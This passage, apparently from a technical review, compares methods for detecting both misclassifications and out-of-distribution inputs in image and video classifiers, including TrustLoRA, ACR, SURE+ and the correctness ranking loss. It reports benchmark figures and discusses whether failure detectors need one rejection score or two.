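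Li and colleagues conclude that a second score helps substantially on far-OOD images but only marginally on near-OOD ones. Their CIFAR-100 results support this, but their results for DINOv3 on ImageNet are less clear. Pairing softmax with ReAct lowered the AURC from 16.8% to 14.6% on near-OOD images and from 4.8% to 3.9% on far-OOD images. DS-F1 also rose more on near-OOD images, by 1.4 points compared with 0.9 on far-OOD images. With a better network, a second score can evidently help when the unfamiliar images resemble familiar ones.

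The training method mattered at least as much. SURE+, Li and colleagues' recipe, mixes training images with each other and with textures, uses an optimiser that favours solutions insensitive to small changes in the weights, and averages the weights over training. For CIFAR-100 with softmax alone, it lowered the AURC from 20.2% to 17.3% on near-OOD images and from 36.8% to 31.4% on far-OOD ones. It also raised the classifier's accuracy from 77.3% to 81.7%, which accounts for part of the drop in AURC.

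In one experiment, Li and colleagues fixed the thresholds using CIFAR-100 validation images, with CIFAR-10 as OOD data, and then tested on CIFAR-100 and handwritten digits.

| Scores used | F1 with thresholds chosen beforehand | F1 with the best thresholds for the test |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 24.4% | 27.2% |
| ReAct | 24.9% | 30.3% |
| Both | 26.0% | 31.9% |

Using both scores still improved on ReAct alone by 1.1 points. But choosing the thresholds on a different kind of OOD image lowered the pair's F1 by 5.9 points, and ReAct alone with a well-chosen threshold beat the pair with transferred thresholds. The F1 values are low because digits dominated the test. With equal numbers of digits and CIFAR-100 images, accepting everything would give an F1 above 50%, so the digits must have outnumbered the familiar images by more than three to one.

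This experiment had real OOD images for choosing thresholds. Someone without such images could set the softmax threshold using misclassified held-out examples, as DeVries and Taylor did. These errors would be of little use for setting the OOD score's threshold if that score resembled GRAM, because such a score gives errors and correct answers similar values. Errors may therefore work worst as a proxy for OOD images with the OOD scores that add most to softmax.

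### Familiar classes under changed conditions

Photographs of familiar animals taken in fog look unlike the training photographs. A failure-detection test can include them without anyone deciding whether fog makes a picture OOD, because it only matters whether the classifier labels them correctly.

Zhu and Zhang built TrustLoRA for this broader task. It relies on low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a way of fine-tuning a network without changing its original weights. For a layer with weight matrix W and input x, the adapted output is

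z = (W + BA)x

where A and B are much smaller matrices. TrustLoRA keeps A at its random starting values and trains only B. One adapter learns from altered copies of the training images, using a method called AugMix that encourages the network to give every copy of an image the same answer. A second adapter learns from outlier exposure. TrustLoRA then adds a weighted mixture of the two to the network:

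adapter = (1 − α) · (AugMix adapter) + α · (outlier adapter)

The user can give one kind of failure more weight than the other by changing α, without retraining. Zhu and Zhang used α = 0.5 throughout. The detector's score is ordinary softmax confidence.

They tested it on 15 kinds of corruption combined with six OOD datasets. The table gives AUROCs at the mildest level of corruption, and its last column gives the AURC for detecting both kinds of failure.

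| Data and adapter | Errors | OOD | Both | AURC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, AugMix | 90.5% | 87.9% | 90.7% | 3.7% |
| CIFAR-10, outlier exposure | 89.9% | 96.1% | 93.5% | 4.4% |
| CIFAR-10, TrustLoRA | 91.4% | 93.7% | 93.7% | 2.9% |
| CIFAR-100, AugMix | 84.5% | 75.4% | 84.7% | 14.1% |
| CIFAR-100, outlier exposure | 83.7% | 82.4% | 87.2% | 14.7% |
| CIFAR-100, TrustLoRA | 84.0% | 83.5% | 87.3% | 13.0% |

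TrustLoRA's AUROC for both failures is barely higher than that of the outlier adapter alone, but its AURC is clearly lower. Much of the difference in AURC probably comes from higher accuracy. On the corrupted images, the network classified 90.8% of CIFAR-10 and 70.3% of CIFAR-100 correctly with TrustLoRA, compared with 87.4% and 64.0% with the outlier adapter. TrustLoRA's advantage in AUROC was larger at the strongest corruption tested on CIFAR-100, 84.4% against 82.1%.

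Zhu and Zhang argue that merging separate adapters works better than training on both goals at once, because the goals conflict. Training for corrupted images pulls unusual pictures towards the known classes, while outlier exposure pushes them away. Their evidence is mixed. At the mildest corruption on CIFAR-100, TrustLoRA had a better AURC than a network trained on both goals (13.0% against 13.9%). At the next level, its AURC was worse (14.9% against 14.3%), although its AUROC was still higher.

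They also subtracted the outlier adapter from a network, which made OOD detection worse but hardly changed error detection. So the weights that outlier exposure changes seem to have little to do with recognising errors, which is further evidence that the two abilities are partly separate.

### Failures in video

*Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection* examines classifiers that combine two or more sources of information, usually video and optical flow, which records motion between frames. Each source has its own branch of the network, and a further classifier combines the branches' outputs. The researchers noticed that when the network was wrong, the combined prediction was often less confident than the prediction from one of the branches. This happened 52.4% more often among errors than among correct answers on the HAC dataset, and 22% to 32% more often on three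 other datasets.

Their training method, ACR, penalises this drop. With conf as the combined confidence and conf₁ and conf₂ as the confidences of the branches, the penalty is

½ · [max(0, conf₁ − conf) + max(0, conf₂ − conf)]

The penalty is zero if the combined prediction is at least as confident as both branches. The network can reduce it by combining the evidence better or by lowering an overconfident branch's confidence.

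ACR also creates failures by swapping some video features with optical-flow features. It splits each altered example's label between the true class and an extra outlier class, giving the outlier class more weight when more features are swapped. This resembles OpenMix's blending of images but needs no outside outliers. The idea for the penalty came from the network's own errors, but the network trains on artificial stand-ins.

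The researchers mixed clips from HMDB51, the training dataset, with OOD clips from HAC. The detector had to separate correct answers from both errors and OOD clips. ACR raised the AUROC from 94.1% to 96.8%. At the threshold that accepts 95% of correct answers, it reduced the share of errors and OOD clips accepted from 39.4% to 20.5%. This test used only one pair of datasets, so it is unclear how far the result extends to other kinds of unfamiliar video.

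### What learning from errors adds in a joint test

All three groups also tested the correctness ranking loss (CRL), which Moon and colleagues proposed in 2020. CRL tracks how often the network classifies each example correctly during training, and encourages higher confidence on those it gets right more often. Like the confidence branch, it uses the network's own mistakes and needs no outliers. Zhu and Zhang compared it with outlier exposure on mildly corrupted images, training each network from scratch.

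| Data and training | Errors | OOD | Both | AURC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 88.6% | 86.2% | 89.5% | 5.6% |
| CIFAR-10, CRL | 90.0% | 86.3% | 90.4% | 5.0% |
| CIFAR-10, outlier exposure | 88.8% | 92.0% | 91.7% | 5.1% |
| CIFAR-100, ordinary | 84.7% | 69.4% | 83.0% | 16.4% |
| CIFAR-100, CRL | 85.8% | 71.0% | 83.9% | 15.2% |
| CIFAR-100, outlier exposure | 83.1% | 84.7% | 87.1–87.7% | 14.9% |

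(Zhu and Zhang give two slightly different figures for the range in the last row.)

On OOD detection alone, learning from errors with CRL looks almost useless next to outlier exposure. It gained 0.1 points on CIFAR-10 and 1.5 on CIFAR-100, while outlier exposure gained 5.8 and 15.2. Yet the two methods had nearly the same AURC, because CRL ranked errors better and left the classifier more accurate, which made up for the OOD images it missed. At the strongest corruption, CRL even had a slightly lower AURC on both datasets. The network trained with CRL was therefore about as safe to use on these mixtures as one trained on real outliers, which the OOD test alone would not show.

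The other two studies are less favourable. On video, CRL raised the AUROC for errors on HMDB51 from 88.3% to 90.4% but left the joint AUROC unchanged at 94.1%. It did reduce the share of failures accepted from 39.4% to 32.3%. Li and colleagues found that CRL added little, so they removed it when they turned an older recipe, SURE, into SURE+. On CIFAR-100, removing it improved the AURC on far-OOD images from 36.8% to 35.2%. With DINOv3 on ImageNet, removing it worsened the AURC from 4.0% to 4.3%.

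A joint test does not favor every detector that learns from errors. In the CIFAR-100 comparison by Cen and colleagues, the 2018 confidence branch was no better than softmax at detecting either errors or OOD images, so it would not have beaten softmax on any mixture of the two.

### One score or two

Xia and Bouganis argue that a single score can mix ambiguity between known classes with unfamiliarity if the user discards the answer in both cases. Researchers usually want to distinguish these two kinds of uncertainty, but the reason for a rejection doesn't matter when the response is always the same. The optimal joint rule also mixes the two, by adding a multiple of the density ratio to the error rate.

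Li and colleagues reply that it is hard to design a single score for both tasks. The results for energy and GRAM support this for current scores, but any pair of thresholds is equivalent to one score, the smaller of the two margins by which an input passes them. A combined score can also accept an input that narrowly fails one test but easily passes the other, which two thresholds would reject. However, two scores are easier to adjust. If lorries become more common, the animal classifier's owner can raise the OOD threshold without changing the other.

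The case for separate scores is stronger when misclassified and unfamiliar inputs need different responses. The owner might send the blurred cat to a person for review, or ask for a sharper photograph. The lorry needs a new class and new labels, and reviewing it as a possible dog would waste time. Suppose the owner collects rejected photographs to label new classes. Detector A's 800 rejections include 100 animals, or 12.5%, while detector B's 780 include only 30, or 3.8%. Detector B is better for this purpose, and the ordinary OOD test correctly ranked it higher. A real example is the weld-quality system that used rejections to decide when to buy new labels, because familiar but difficult welds could trigger unnecessary labelling.

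Cen and colleagues found that softmax confidence gives errors and OOD images nearly the same scores, so it cannot separate the two among rejected inputs. A score trained only on errors has a similar problem, since it estimates how likely the classifier is to be wrong but not why. A second score that responds to unfamiliarity could separate them. An input that failed the OOD threshold would then go to the person who defines new classes, and one that failed only the confidence threshold would go to a reviewer.

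The joint tests do not measure how well this would work. Li and colleagues describe their detector as first checking whether an input is ID and then whether its label can be trusted, but DS-F1 treats both kinds of rejection alike. Swapping the roles of the two scores would not change DS-F1, even if the swap sent every lorry to the reviewer and every blurred cat to the person defining new classes. The tests of SIRC, TrustLoRA and ACR likewise end in a single decision to accept or reject. A test of separate responses would have to count how many rejected errors and how many rejected OOD inputs reached the right person.
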